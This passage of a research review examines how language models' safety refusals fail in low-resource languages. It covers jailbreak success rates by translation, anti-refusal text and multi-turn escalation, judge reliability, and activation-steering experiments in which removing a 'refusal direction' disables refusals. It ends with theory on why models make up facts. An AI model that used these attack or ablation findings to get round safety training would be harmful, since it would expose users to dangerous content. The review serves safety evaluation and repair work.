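| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 | 40 | 60 | 43 | 43 | 85 |

The three smallest models become less safe in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones under both attacks. Their refusals fail in almost every language, so the remaining differences probably reflect how well they can follow the request. A tester who checked only low-resource languages would underestimate how easily the attacks succeed in English.

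GPT-4o appears equally safe in every language tested when given plain requests, but when text discouraging refusal is added, its unsafe rate is 15% in English and 82% in Bengali. Testing only plain requests could have missed a gap in its safety training because they were too easy to refuse. Training-data coverage predicts only part of the pattern, since the rate in Turkish is 5%, lower than in English.

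For Claude Sonnet 4, the anti-refusal text succeeds 48% of the time in Swahili, 45% in Chinese, 13% in Bengali and never in English. English is well protected, perhaps because most safety training is in English. The amount of pretraining text can't explain why the anti-refusal text succeeds much more often in Chinese than in Bengali, since Chinese has far more web text.

### What a judge counts as success

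Studies of jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, and the choice of judge can change it enormously. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight kinds of attack on three small models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using 50 AdvBench requests. One attack was translation into the four low-resource languages from the 2023 GPT-4 study, with the best of the four replies counting for each request. Three judges assessed the results:

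| Judge | Successes for translated requests | Rank among eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 96.0% | Highest |
| Trained classifier | 62.7% | Highest |
| Qwen3-30B with detailed instructions | 2.7% | Lowest |

The keyword judge counts any reply as a success unless it contains a typical phrase of refusal. Gibberish therefore counts as a success, and so does a translation of the request. The classifier learned to score replies from pairs in which people had preferred one answer to the other. Qwen3-30B, a larger language model, followed the scoring instructions from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, which give each reply the score

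(1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is how specific the answer is, and c is how convincing it is, both on a scale from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer rated 1 on both scales. A reply counts as a success if it scores above 0.5, so an answer rated 3 on both scales narrowly fails.

Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna replies that the classifier's scoring model had selected as the best. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English, apparently treating it as a translation task. The classifier nevertheless counted 80% of the Vicuna cases as successful attacks.

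The strictest judge also rated Vicuna as less harmful when requests were translated. It counted 24% of the plain English requests as successes, but only 6% of the translated ones, even with four attempts at each. A study that scored replies by keywords would have reported the same replies as evidence of a severe safety failure.

The 2023 results may still be correct. Yong and colleagues sorted GPT-4's replies by hand and did not count translations or nonsense as answers. GPT-4 was also probably much more capable in Zulu than these small models. The 2.7% figure may be too low, because nobody checked Qwen3-30B's judgments against human labels, and it could be too strict with clumsy but usable answers.

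*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) makes the general point that replies in poorly covered languages vary so much that tests often confuse safety failures with grammatical ones. This error is largest in the languages with the least training data. A careless judge can therefore create the predicted pattern, in which attack success rates rise as the model understands less.

### Translation quality

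Poor translation can have the opposite effect and hide a gap, because a model can't answer a harmful request that makes no sense. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, from May 2026, investigates this in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa with seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. For plain requests, the researchers used only the 47 that survived machine translation best, judged by translating them back into English and comparing the result with the original.

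Plain translated requests mostly failed to get harmful replies. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave them more than 10% of the time, at 17% in isiZulu and 13% in Swahili. Language clearly affected how often replies were irrelevant or nonsensical, but its effect on harmful replies was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). With so few requests, that result is weak evidence that language makes no difference to harmful replies. English also had the lowest rate of harmful replies for every model.

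The researchers contrast these low rates with an 83% rate in Swahili that they attribute to Deng and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The comparison exaggerates the progress since 2023, because the 83% must come from the tests with the added jailbreak prompt. For plain requests, Deng and colleagues' three low-resource languages averaged 14.9%. The three rates add up to 44.8 points, and Bengali accounts for 28.3 of those, so the rate in Swahili can't have been above 16.5%.

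Users got harmful replies far more often when they led up to the harmful request over several messages. With machine-translated messages, the average rate of harmful replies was 73% in English, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Swahili, 49% in isiZulu and 46% in isiXhosa. These rates rise with the amount of web text in each language, the opposite of the simple prediction. Afrikaans and Swahili each make up about 0.0095% of Common Crawl, yet Afrikaans had the higher rate, perhaps because models benefit from its similarity to Dutch.

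The researchers attribute the low success rates in isiZulu and isiXhosa to poor translation. Success correlated strongly with translation quality, at 0.87 to 0.92 depending on the measure. But the languages with the worst translations also have the least web text, so the correlation can't distinguish the effect of badly translated prompts from the effect of the models being worse at those languages.

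Native speakers then corrected the opening messages and continued the conversations themselves. The rate of harmful replies rose by about 12 points in isiXhosa and 13 in isiZulu, but also by 15 points in English, where there was nothing to translate. The speakers could adapt to each reply, while the automated test sent fixed messages. Their skill in conversation could therefore explain the entire increase in isiXhosa and isiZulu. Better translation probably helped too, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

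### Newer models in seven African languages

The most informative results on recent commercial models come from *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in seven African languages. The team translated 100 harmful requests from an existing English set, made versions of them adapted to African settings, and wrote 343 new requests. Native speakers corrected the machine translations. GPT-4.1 classified each reply as a harmful answer, a refusal or a "deflection", which neither refuses nor gives what the user asked for.

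Across all harmful requests and 16 models, the average rate of harmful answers was 15.8% in English and 17.2% in the African languages. Refusals changed much more, falling from 78.1% to 62.7%, while deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. Akinode and colleagues conclude that using the African languages mainly led to off-target replies, because the models often failed to understand the request.

The directly translated requests show a larger gap in harmful answers. They also allow a cleaner comparison, since they preserve the original content in every language. These are the percentages of harmful answers to them for five of the models:

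| Model | English | Swahili | Hausa | Amharic | isiXhosa | Igbo | Chichewa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 11 | 34 | 8 | 33 | 34 | 47 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 27 | 22 | 14 | 30 |

With only 100 requests, differences of a few points could be chance. The gap between English and the low-resource languages is still clear in DeepSeek-3.2 and especially in Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It is much smaller in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, though both still seem slightly weaker in some of the languages than in English. Claude Haiku 4.5 does as well as Claude Opus 4.8 in English, so a tester could not have guessed from its English results how safe it is in Yoruba.

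Models' ability varies across languages in a similar way. Anthropic reports three Claude models' scores on a general-knowledge test, professionally translated into 14 languages, as percentages of each model's English score. The weakest of the three reaches 94% in German, 78% in Swahili and 53% in Yoruba, while the other two reach about 80% in Yoruba.

The table gives some support to a ranking by resources. Akinode and colleagues rank Swahili highest of the seven, followed by Hausa and Amharic, with Igbo, Chichewa and Yoruba at the bottom. Swahili is among the safest for most of the models, and Yoruba among the least safe. But *LSR*, which ranked languages by their digital footprint, put Yoruba ahead of Hausa and Igbo. A tester who used that ranking would have expected Yoruba to be the safest of the three, but it has the highest or joint highest rate for four of the five models. A developer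 would have to choose between the two rankings before seeing any results.

### People and judges disagree most where models are weakest

Akinode and colleagues also had three native speakers label replies to 50 harmful requests from five models, in six of the languages. The majority labels, averaged over the models, were:

| Language | Refused | Harmful answer | Deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% |
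| Hausa | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% |
| Chichewa | 36.4% | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Yoruba | 26.8% | 34.4% | 38.8% |
| Igbo | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% |

The models refused least often in Amharic, but they also gave the fewest harmful answers in it. They gave the most harmful answers in Hausa. Judging by the deflections, they understood Hausa about as well as Swahili, but they refused less often in Hausa. This again resembles a peak in harmful answers at middling training-data coverage. A tester who began with the languages with the fewest refusals would test Amharic first and Hausa near the end.

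Akinode and colleagues place Amharic level with Hausa in resources, so Amharic's high rate of deflection is surprising. They suggest the cause is its Ge'ez script, which tokenizers split into many more pieces than Latin text. The number of tokens per word is a poor measure of a language's share of the training data, but it might be useful for predicting whether a model will struggle to read that language.

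GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority of the annotators on 80% of the Swahili replies, but only 57% of the Amharic ones and 58% of the Igbo ones. Across all six languages, its agreement was 65%, and newer judges were only a little better, at 68% for Claude Opus 5 and 70% for Gemini 3.5. Small differences between languages in the automated results therefore can't support a detailed ranking.

A model may deflect a request even when it understands it. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of the harmful requests in English, a language it plainly understands, and 44% in the African languages. Some of these replies may be cautious answers that avoid the harmful part. Its refusals fell from 76% in English to 54% in the African languages, but its rate of harmful answers hardly changed, from 2.1% to 2.4%, so refusal rates alone would make it look much less safe in the African languages than in English.

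The content of the request also matters. Averaged over the seven African languages, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to about 3% of the directly translated requests but 11% of those adapted to African settings. Its rate in English rose from 1% to 7%, so much of the increase came from the content rather than the language. The adapted requests mention local examinations, institutions and places, which safety training may cover thinly even in English. A test that only translates standard English requests would miss this weakness.

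### Government and company tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) is the full report on the ten-language exercise mentioned earlier. The exercise tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two downloadable models from 2024. On average, 85% of one model's replies and 74% of the other's were acceptable, and every language was within about 10% to 15% of English.

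The models' weak spots didn't follow the amount of web text in each language. When prompts tried to override the models' instructions, only about half the replies were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Swahili for at least one of the models, even though Japanese has far more web text than the other two. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages, trailing the best one by 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in a single category, so one model's result was little help in predicting the other's.

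The automated judge and the human annotators disagreed most often in Japanese (19% of replies), followed by Telugu (15%). The most common cause was replies that gave harmful information after a warning, which the judge often accepted as safe. This error makes a model look safer than it is, whereas keyword matching makes a model that gives confused replies look more dangerous than it is.

Companies rarely test their own models in low-resource languages. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, and found minimal differences between the languages. None of the seven is low-resource by the Common Crawl rule. The result suggests that a leading model can refuse about equally well in several major languages, but it doesn't show how well the model refuses in Yoruba or isiXhosa, where the independent tests found the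 largest gaps.

Academic research also centres on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found a large and growing gap in research attention between English and other languages, including high-resource ones.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026), a systematic review, criticizes earlier surveys for putting African languages into a general low-resource category. This grouping makes it hard to test a ranking of languages, because models can fail in quite different ways in Hausa and Amharic even when both are in the same group.

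The Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI companies, says in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training is rarely done in languages other than English, and then only in a handful of high-resource ones. The group recommends checking automated judges separately in each language and reporting results by language instead of as a single score. A model that gives harmful answers to 2% of requests in nine languages and 50% in a tenth has an average of 6.8%, which could easily be mistaken for a small weakness in every language. The group also notes that commercial products often have separate filters that screen requests and replies, and that it is unclear whether the model, the filters or both get worse outside English. If the filters get worse, measuring the model's training coverage won't reveal the problem, because the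 filters have their own training data.

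## What happens inside the model when a refusal fails

When a model answers a harmful request in Amharic that it would refuse in English, there are two possible explanations. In a recognition failure, the model doesn't detect that the request is harmful. In an action failure, it detects the harm but doesn't refuse. Both produce the same reply, so researchers look for the difference in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

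How useful training coverage is as a warning sign depends on why the refusal fails. If the model fails to recognise harm because it learned too little of the language, coverage should be a good guide and more pretraining text should help. If the model recognises the harm but still doesn't refuse, the failure could occur in a language it reads fairly well, and a small adjustment might fix it.

### Measuring harmfulness in activations

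At each layer of its calculations, a model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers usually take the list for the last token of a prompt, because by then the model has read the whole request. They average these lists over many harmful prompts to get μ_H, and over many harmless prompts to get μ_N. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the averages, divided by its length:

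v = (μ_H − μ_N) / |μ_H − μ_N|

If h is the list for a new prompt, its harmfulness score is the projection onto this direction, s = h·v.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 4) for harmful prompts and (2, 0) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful prompt scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2, and the average harmless one scores 1.2. A new prompt at (4, 5) scores 6.4, so it looks harmful.

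Researchers can also edit the activations while the model is running. Subtracting s × v sets the score to zero, and adding λ × v raises it by λ. If the model refuses less often after the subtraction or more often after the addition, the direction affects its behaviour and isn't merely correlated with harmful prompts.

### The case for recognition failures

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. They computed the refusal direction from the English prompts alone. When they removed it, models refused far less often in nearly all the other languages. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, and the directions were all roughly parallel. Models therefore seem to use much the same internal signal to refuse in every language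 where they refuse reliably.

That makes it harder to explain why refusals fail in Yoruba, where Llama 3.1 8B complied with 83% of the harmful requests, compared with 2% in English. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to poor separation between the activations for harmful and harmless prompts. These formed distinct clusters in English, but in other languages the clusters were closer together, and the harmful prompts that the model answered lay between them.

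Their own numbers fit this explanation only partly. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares how close each prompt is to its own group and to the other group. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap. Llama scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German, yet it complied with only 3.5% of the harmful requests in German. A tester who relied on this score would have expected Llama to comply more often in German than in Yoruba.

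*The Hidden Space of Safety* (Verma and Bharadwaj, 2025) compared models before and after training on human preferences. It used toxic and non-toxic sentences in four languages and measured how much of the variation in activations came from the difference between the two groups. In Llama 2, this share rose by 60 percentage points in English, but by only 27 in German, 20 in Hindi and 10 in Chinese. Safety training in English evidently carried over to the other languages incompletely. However, the order of the languages doesn't follow the amount of web text in each, since Chinese has far more than Hindi, and the experiment included no low-resource language. Separating toxic sentences from non-toxic ones is also a different task from recognising a harmful request.

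*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* also blames low-resource safety failures on poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts.

### Refusals in 23 languages

The main evidence for action failures comes from Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They extended the translated prompts to 23 languages and gave each of three models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests per language. They grouped the languages by the usual Common Crawl tiers, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply was a refusal. These are the average percentages of harmful requests that the models refused:

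| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 |

The judge was told to count garbled and irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so a missed refusal here isn't necessarily a harmful answer. In a check of 600 replies in low-resource languages, the judge agreed with human labels on 92.5%. In most of the disagreements, the judge had wrongly counted a reply as a refusal, so the true refusal rates in these languages are probably a little lower.

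The tiers predict very well which languages have the lowest refusal rates. For each model, the six low-resource languages have the six lowest rates of the 23 languages. A tester choosing six languages at random would expect to find only one or two of them.

The two higher tiers are harder to tell apart. Llama refused only 57% of the harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language, which is less than in six of the seven medium-resource languages. But this figure depends heavily on the judge. When Aziz and colleagues scored the same replies with two specialised safety classifiers, the Japanese refusal rate was 65% with one and 95% with the other.

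Web shares are much less helpful within the lowest tier. The table gives the percentages of harmful and harmless requests that each model refused:

| Language | Qwen, harmful | Qwen, harmless | Gemma, harmful | Gemma, harmless | Llama, harmful | Llama, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 22.9 | 9.0 | 86.2 | 1.0 | 38.6 | 0.8 |
| Amharic | 4.4 | 5.4 | 72.7 | 14.4 | 9.8 | 7.0 |
| Burmese | 29.5 | 8.4 | 54.9 | 3.8 | 40.2 | 8.0 |
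| Khmer | 31.1 | 7.0 | 74.3 | 5.4 | 44.8 | 5.2 |
| Sinhala | 41.4 | 11.6 | 67.0 | 5.8 | 40.9 | 4.8 |
| Yoruba | 43.5 | 39.8 | 66.6 | 30.4 | 20.8 | 9.8 |

Qwen refused 4% of the harmful requests in Amharic and 44% in Yoruba, although each language makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl. More precise web shares couldn't have predicted the refusal rates for all three models, because a language's share is the same for every model but the order of refusal rates differs. Yoruba has the highest refusal rate of the six languages for Qwen and the second-lowest for Gemma and Llama.

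Qwen's result in Yoruba isn't really a success, because it also refused 40% of the harmless requests, only about 4 points below its rate for harmful ones. It also failed to distinguish the two in Amharic, where it refused almost nothing of either kind and its rate for harmful requests was about 1 point lower than for harmless ones. These differences are the two worst among Qwen's six languages.

This subtraction also makes the ranking of weak languages more similar across models. The rank correlation for the six languages, averaged over the three pairs of models, is close to zero for refusals of harmful requests alone, but 0.62 for the difference between the two refusal rates. After the subtraction, Yoruba is among the two weakest languages for every model, and Amharic is for Qwen and Llama. Six languages give only rough evidence, but the result suggests that some of the disorder within the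 lowest tier comes from counting indiscriminate refusals as safe behaviour.

### Scores that fall short

Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages combined and used it to score prompts in all 23. They measured separation by AUC, the chance that a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one. Most languages were above 0.85, and even the weakest were well above the chance level of 0.5. In several cases, AUC was high even though the model rarely refused.

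A high AUC is compatible with few refusals because it depends only on the order of the scores. In low-resource languages, the scores of harmful prompts were lower on average. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score is above 4, and four harmful and four harmless requests have these invented scores:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.4, 5.9, 6.5, 7.0 | 0.4, 0.9, 1.5, 2.0 |
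| Low-resource language | 2.8, 3.2, 3.6, 4.4 | −0.5, 0.3, 0.9, 1.6 |

In both languages, every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 1. But the model refuses all four harmful requests in English and only one in the other language. Lowering the threshold for that language from 4 to 2 would fix this. So would adding 2 to each of its scores, since all the harmful requests would then be above 4 and all the harmless ones below it. Adding 3 would make the model refuse a harmless request too, because its score would rise from 1.6 to 4.6.

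Real models have no explicit threshold, but editing their activations had similar effects. Removing the direction at a middle layer cut refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages to nearly zero for Qwen and below 15% for Gemma and Llama. Adding it restored many but not all refusals in low-resource languages, though Qwen needed a larger addition there than in high-resource languages to reach its highest refusal rate.

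These results show that in many of the failures, the model had at least some information about harm. They don't fully separate recognising harm from acting on it, because a lower score could mean that the model recognises the harm less strongly. The direction may also mix the two, because it comes from comparing harmful prompts, which these models mostly refuse in high-resource languages, with harmless ones, which they mostly answer. Wang and colleagues built their "refusal direction" in nearly the same way, and they cite later research showing that models encode harmfulness and refusal differently.

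### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

The harmless prompts in this test were ordinary instructions that look nothing like harmful requests, so a model could separate the two groups by alarming words alone, without identifying what the user wants. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this with XSTest, which contains harmless requests worded like dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program, along with harmful counterparts.

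They trained a simple classifier on a model's activations for English prompts, then applied it to nine other languages. These are some of the AUCs for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Language | Ordinary harmless prompts | Dangerous-sounding harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

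In Amharic, the classifier did little better than a coin toss once alarming words stopped being a reliable clue. The results for a second model, Aya Expanse 8B, were similar. (The paper once describes its harmful prompts as safe, but this seems to be a slip, since the sizes of its two groups match the unsafe and safe parts of XSTest.)

Poor translation could produce the same pattern. To check, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. The Telugu and Vietnamese prompts matched the originals about equally well, yet the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. This is useful evidence against poor translation as the cause, but a general similarity measure could miss small errors, and changing one or two words can turn a harmless XSTest prompt into a harmful one.

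AUC also fell more in languages that the tokenizer splits into more pieces per word. After accounting for this and translation quality, the effect of resource tier was no longer statistically significant. Nine languages are too few to determine which factor is responsible.

Balani and Panda conclude that the models' representation of harmfulness gets worse in low-resource languages. If so, a model can fail to recognize harm as well as fail to act on it. It might rate a threat in Amharic as more harmful than a request for a recipe, but be unable to distinguish the threat from an innocent question that uses the same words. Lowering its threshold for refusal would then make it refuse more harmful requests, but also more of these innocent questions. A test whose harmless prompts were all ordinary ones, like recipes, wouldn't reveal the mistaken refusals.

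*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reports an even weaker signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language, the researchers took the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts and calculated how much of the English difference it reproduced. Most results were below 10%. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Several results were slightly negative, meaning harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average.

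This is hard to reconcile with the high AUCs that Aziz and colleagues found in Amharic and Swahili. A small average difference can still separate two groups whose scores vary little, but if the difference is negative, harmful prompts can't consistently score higher than harmless ones. The choice of prompts and layer may explain part of the conflict. Oppong and colleagues used different requests, which native speakers had corrected, and reported their main results for layer 16 and an English-only direction. Aziz and colleagues combined ten languages and chose the layer for each model where removing the direction reduced refusals most. Oppong and colleagues measured only activations, so their results don't show how often the models refused.

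### Recalibrating with 64 examples

If harmful requests in a language score too low but their scores are still in roughly the right order, a few examples should be enough to find a better threshold. Aziz and colleagues built a repair on this idea by training a small classifier on activations from the high-resource languages, using ten directions instead of one, and then adding 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. When the classifier labels a request harmful, the program adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations. Otherwise it removes the direction, and in both cases the model's parameters stay the same.

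Across the six low-resource languages and three models, refusals of harmful requests rose from 44% to 67%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 13%. The table shows the difference between the two rates, in percentage points:

| Model | Before repair | High-resource examples only | With 64 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
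| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Qwen and Gemma showed most of the improvement without any examples from the target language. Llama got worse without them, so a developer couldn't assume that a threshold set on high-resource languages would work everywhere. Examples from one low-resource language often helped the classifier in others, especially for Gemma.

The repair also worked on harmful requests that native speakers wrote or edited, rather than machine translations from English. Aziz and colleagues tried it on IndoSafety, which contains such requests in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Refusals rose from 6% to 68% for Qwen, from 15% to 89% for Gemma and from 16% to 60% for Llama. IndoSafety has no matching harmless requests, so these results don't show how often the models would refuse innocent questions about the same subjects.

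Aziz and colleagues report that the repair preserved the models' general ability, citing nearly unchanged scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test. But those scores were mostly between 23% and 35% before the repair, and guessing among four options would give 25%. Either the models knew very little in these languages or the test didn't measure what they knew, so there was little measured ability for the repair to damage.

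Some harmful requests still got through, for reasons that differed by model. In 94% of Gemma's remaining failures, the classifier had labelled the request harmless. A better classifier or threshold could fix many of these. In 68% of Qwen's, the classifier had correctly labelled the request harmful and the program had added the direction, but Qwen still didn't refuse. Llama's failures were split about evenly between these two causes.

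Qwen in Amharic is the extreme case. The classifier correctly labelled 84% of the harmful requests, so the program added the direction for them, but Qwen still didn't refuse most of these (52% of all the harmful requests). This looks like an action failure, since information about the harm was present and adding the direction usually didn't produce a refusal. But Qwen's Amharic may be too poor for it to write a recognisable refusal, in which case the judge would have counted a garbled attempt as a non-refusal.

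### Internal scores compared with data share

Unlike a language's web share, an internal measurement can differ between models and between requests. Web share gives the same prediction for Qwen and Gemma in Swahili, although Qwen refused 23% of the harmful requests and Gemma refused 86%. It also can't show which Swahili requests a model is least likely to refuse.

But separation alone is a poor way to rank languages. AUC was high in several languages where refusals were rare, and the silhouette score put Yoruba ahead of German for Llama. The average score of harmful requests could work better, because it reflects the downward shift that AUC doesn't measure. Aziz and colleagues didn't test whether it predicts refusal rates better than web share does.

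*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) makes a small direct comparison using the larger Qwen2.5 14B. The resource class comes from an existing scale from 0 (least resources) to 5 (most).

| Language | Resource class | Silhouette score | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 0.356 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 3 | 0.169 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 2 | 0.085 | 61.5% |
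| Tajik | 1 | 0.065 | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | 1 | 0.046 | 87.9% |

The resource class predicts the order of the languages at least as well as the internal measurement does. It ranks them all correctly except Tajik and Bashkir, which it ranks equal. The silhouette score reverses those two, though their rates are close. The number of speakers would have been a poor predictor, since Yoruba has 47 million native speakers and Belarusian about 5 million.

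Adding the English direction cut missed refusals in Belarusian from about 25% to 1%, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. In Bashkir and Tajik, the signal may have been too weak or in the wrong place. Ivanova took the directions from layer 30, but the Bashkir direction resembled the English one most at layers 35 to 40. Measuring at a single layer could therefore make a language look worse than it is. The translations may also have weakened the signal, since a machine produced them and the person who checked them knew Russian, Turkish and Farsi but wasn't a native speaker of Belarusian, Bashkir or Tajik.

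Computing an internal score also takes much more work than looking up a language's share of web text. It requires harmful and harmless prompts in that language, and a tester who has those prompts could instead send them to the model and read the replies. The score is most useful where the replies are hard to judge, as in Amharic and Igbo, because it depends only on the prompts.

The experiments with refusal rates also cover only a few small models. The three that Aziz and colleagues tested have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Ivanova tested one with 14 billion. Larger models, or models that reason before they answer, may handle harmful requests differently. Outside testers usually can't see a closed model's activations. They can still use resource tiers to choose which group of languages to test first, but not which language to start with in that group.

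## Rare facts and made-up answers

Honesty fails in a different way from refusal, because a false answer usually involves both a missing fact and a failure to admit that it's missing. Let *a* be the share of questions that a model answers correctly, and *g* the share of the rest that it answers falsely instead of declining. The share of all questions that get a false answer is then

(1 − a) × g

A model that answers 60% of questions correctly (*a*) and guesses wrongly on half of the rest (*g*) gives false answers 20% of the time. There is strong evidence that *a* depends on training coverage, but the evidence about *g* is more complicated.

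### Accuracy and the number of relevant documents

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data. For a question about the city where the poet Dante was born, a document was relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. Finding names like these in 2.1 terabytes of public training text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

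BLOOM-176B, a large open model, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The document count is rough: when the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of them contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. But it predicts accuracy better than simpler counts do. For questions with fewer than five relevant documents, the number that mention Dante alone, or Florence alone, no longer correlates with accuracy, so a person's fame is a poor guide to whether a model knows a rare fact about them.

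Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by measuring how well people answered a second set of questions when they could read the background text. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models.

To test causation, the researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a public web dataset. They then picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to those questions, which removed about 30% of the data, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models did about equally badly on questions that originally had few. The second model also had 30% less training, which may explain a small part of the drop.

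This is good evidence for Premise 2, that models perform worse where coverage was thin, and is also encouraging for Premise 4. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for the same questions in five public datasets, and the rank correlations between the datasets' counts were 0.87 to 0.97. A tester who can't see a closed model's training data could therefore count documents in a public dataset and probably rank the questions in nearly the same order. The order of languages, by contrast, can change with a developer's choice of data mix. However, most of the trivia questions concern facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents, and the datasets may agree less about rarer facts.

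The experiments didn't measure *g*. Each prompt began with four questions and their answers, which makes a model more likely to answer the fifth whether or not it has learned the answer.

### The Good–Turing estimate

We can estimate how much a collection of text leaves out, even though no one can count the missing facts. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

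Suppose a collection mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times. Forty famous people have 20 mentions each, and another 200 people have one mention each. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next mention will be about someone new as the share of mentions that are about people mentioned only once. Here that share is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.

We can see why by removing one of the 1,000 mentions at random. There is a 20% chance that the person it names doesn't appear in the other 999, because 200 of the mentions are of people mentioned only once. If the next mention comes from the same kind of text, it should be about a new person roughly 20% of the time.

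The estimate is a share of mentions, not people. In this example, 83% of the people appear only once, but they account for 20% of the mentions.

### A floor on made-up facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to prove that a good predictor of text has to make things up at a certain rate. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. It doesn't apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. They make four assumptions:

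- Each document contains at most one such fact.
- Everything in the training data is true.
- There are far more plausible false statements than true ones.
- No statement missing from the training data is much more likely to be true than the others.

The first two are idealizations that favour the model. If it still has to make things up under these conditions, errors in the training data should make the problem worse.

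The proof also needs a notion of calibration for the statements a model writes. Group the statements by how probable the model is to write them. The model is calibrated if each group has the same total probability in the model's output as in real text. With M as the share of facts in the training data that appear exactly once, the result is roughly

rate of made-up facts ≥ M − miscalibration − two small terms

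One of the bound's two small terms shrinks as false statements increasingly outnumber true ones, and the other shrinks as the training data grows. The bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets, whatever the model's design.

The proof starts from the Good–Turing estimate, which implies that a fraction of about M of the facts in new text will be missing from the training data. A calibrated model must therefore give roughly that much probability to unseen statements. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

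A model that only repeated facts from its training data would never make anything up, but it would also give no probability to new facts, which account for a share M of real text. It would therefore be miscalibrated by at least M, so the floor on its rate of made-up answers would drop to zero.

### The birthday example

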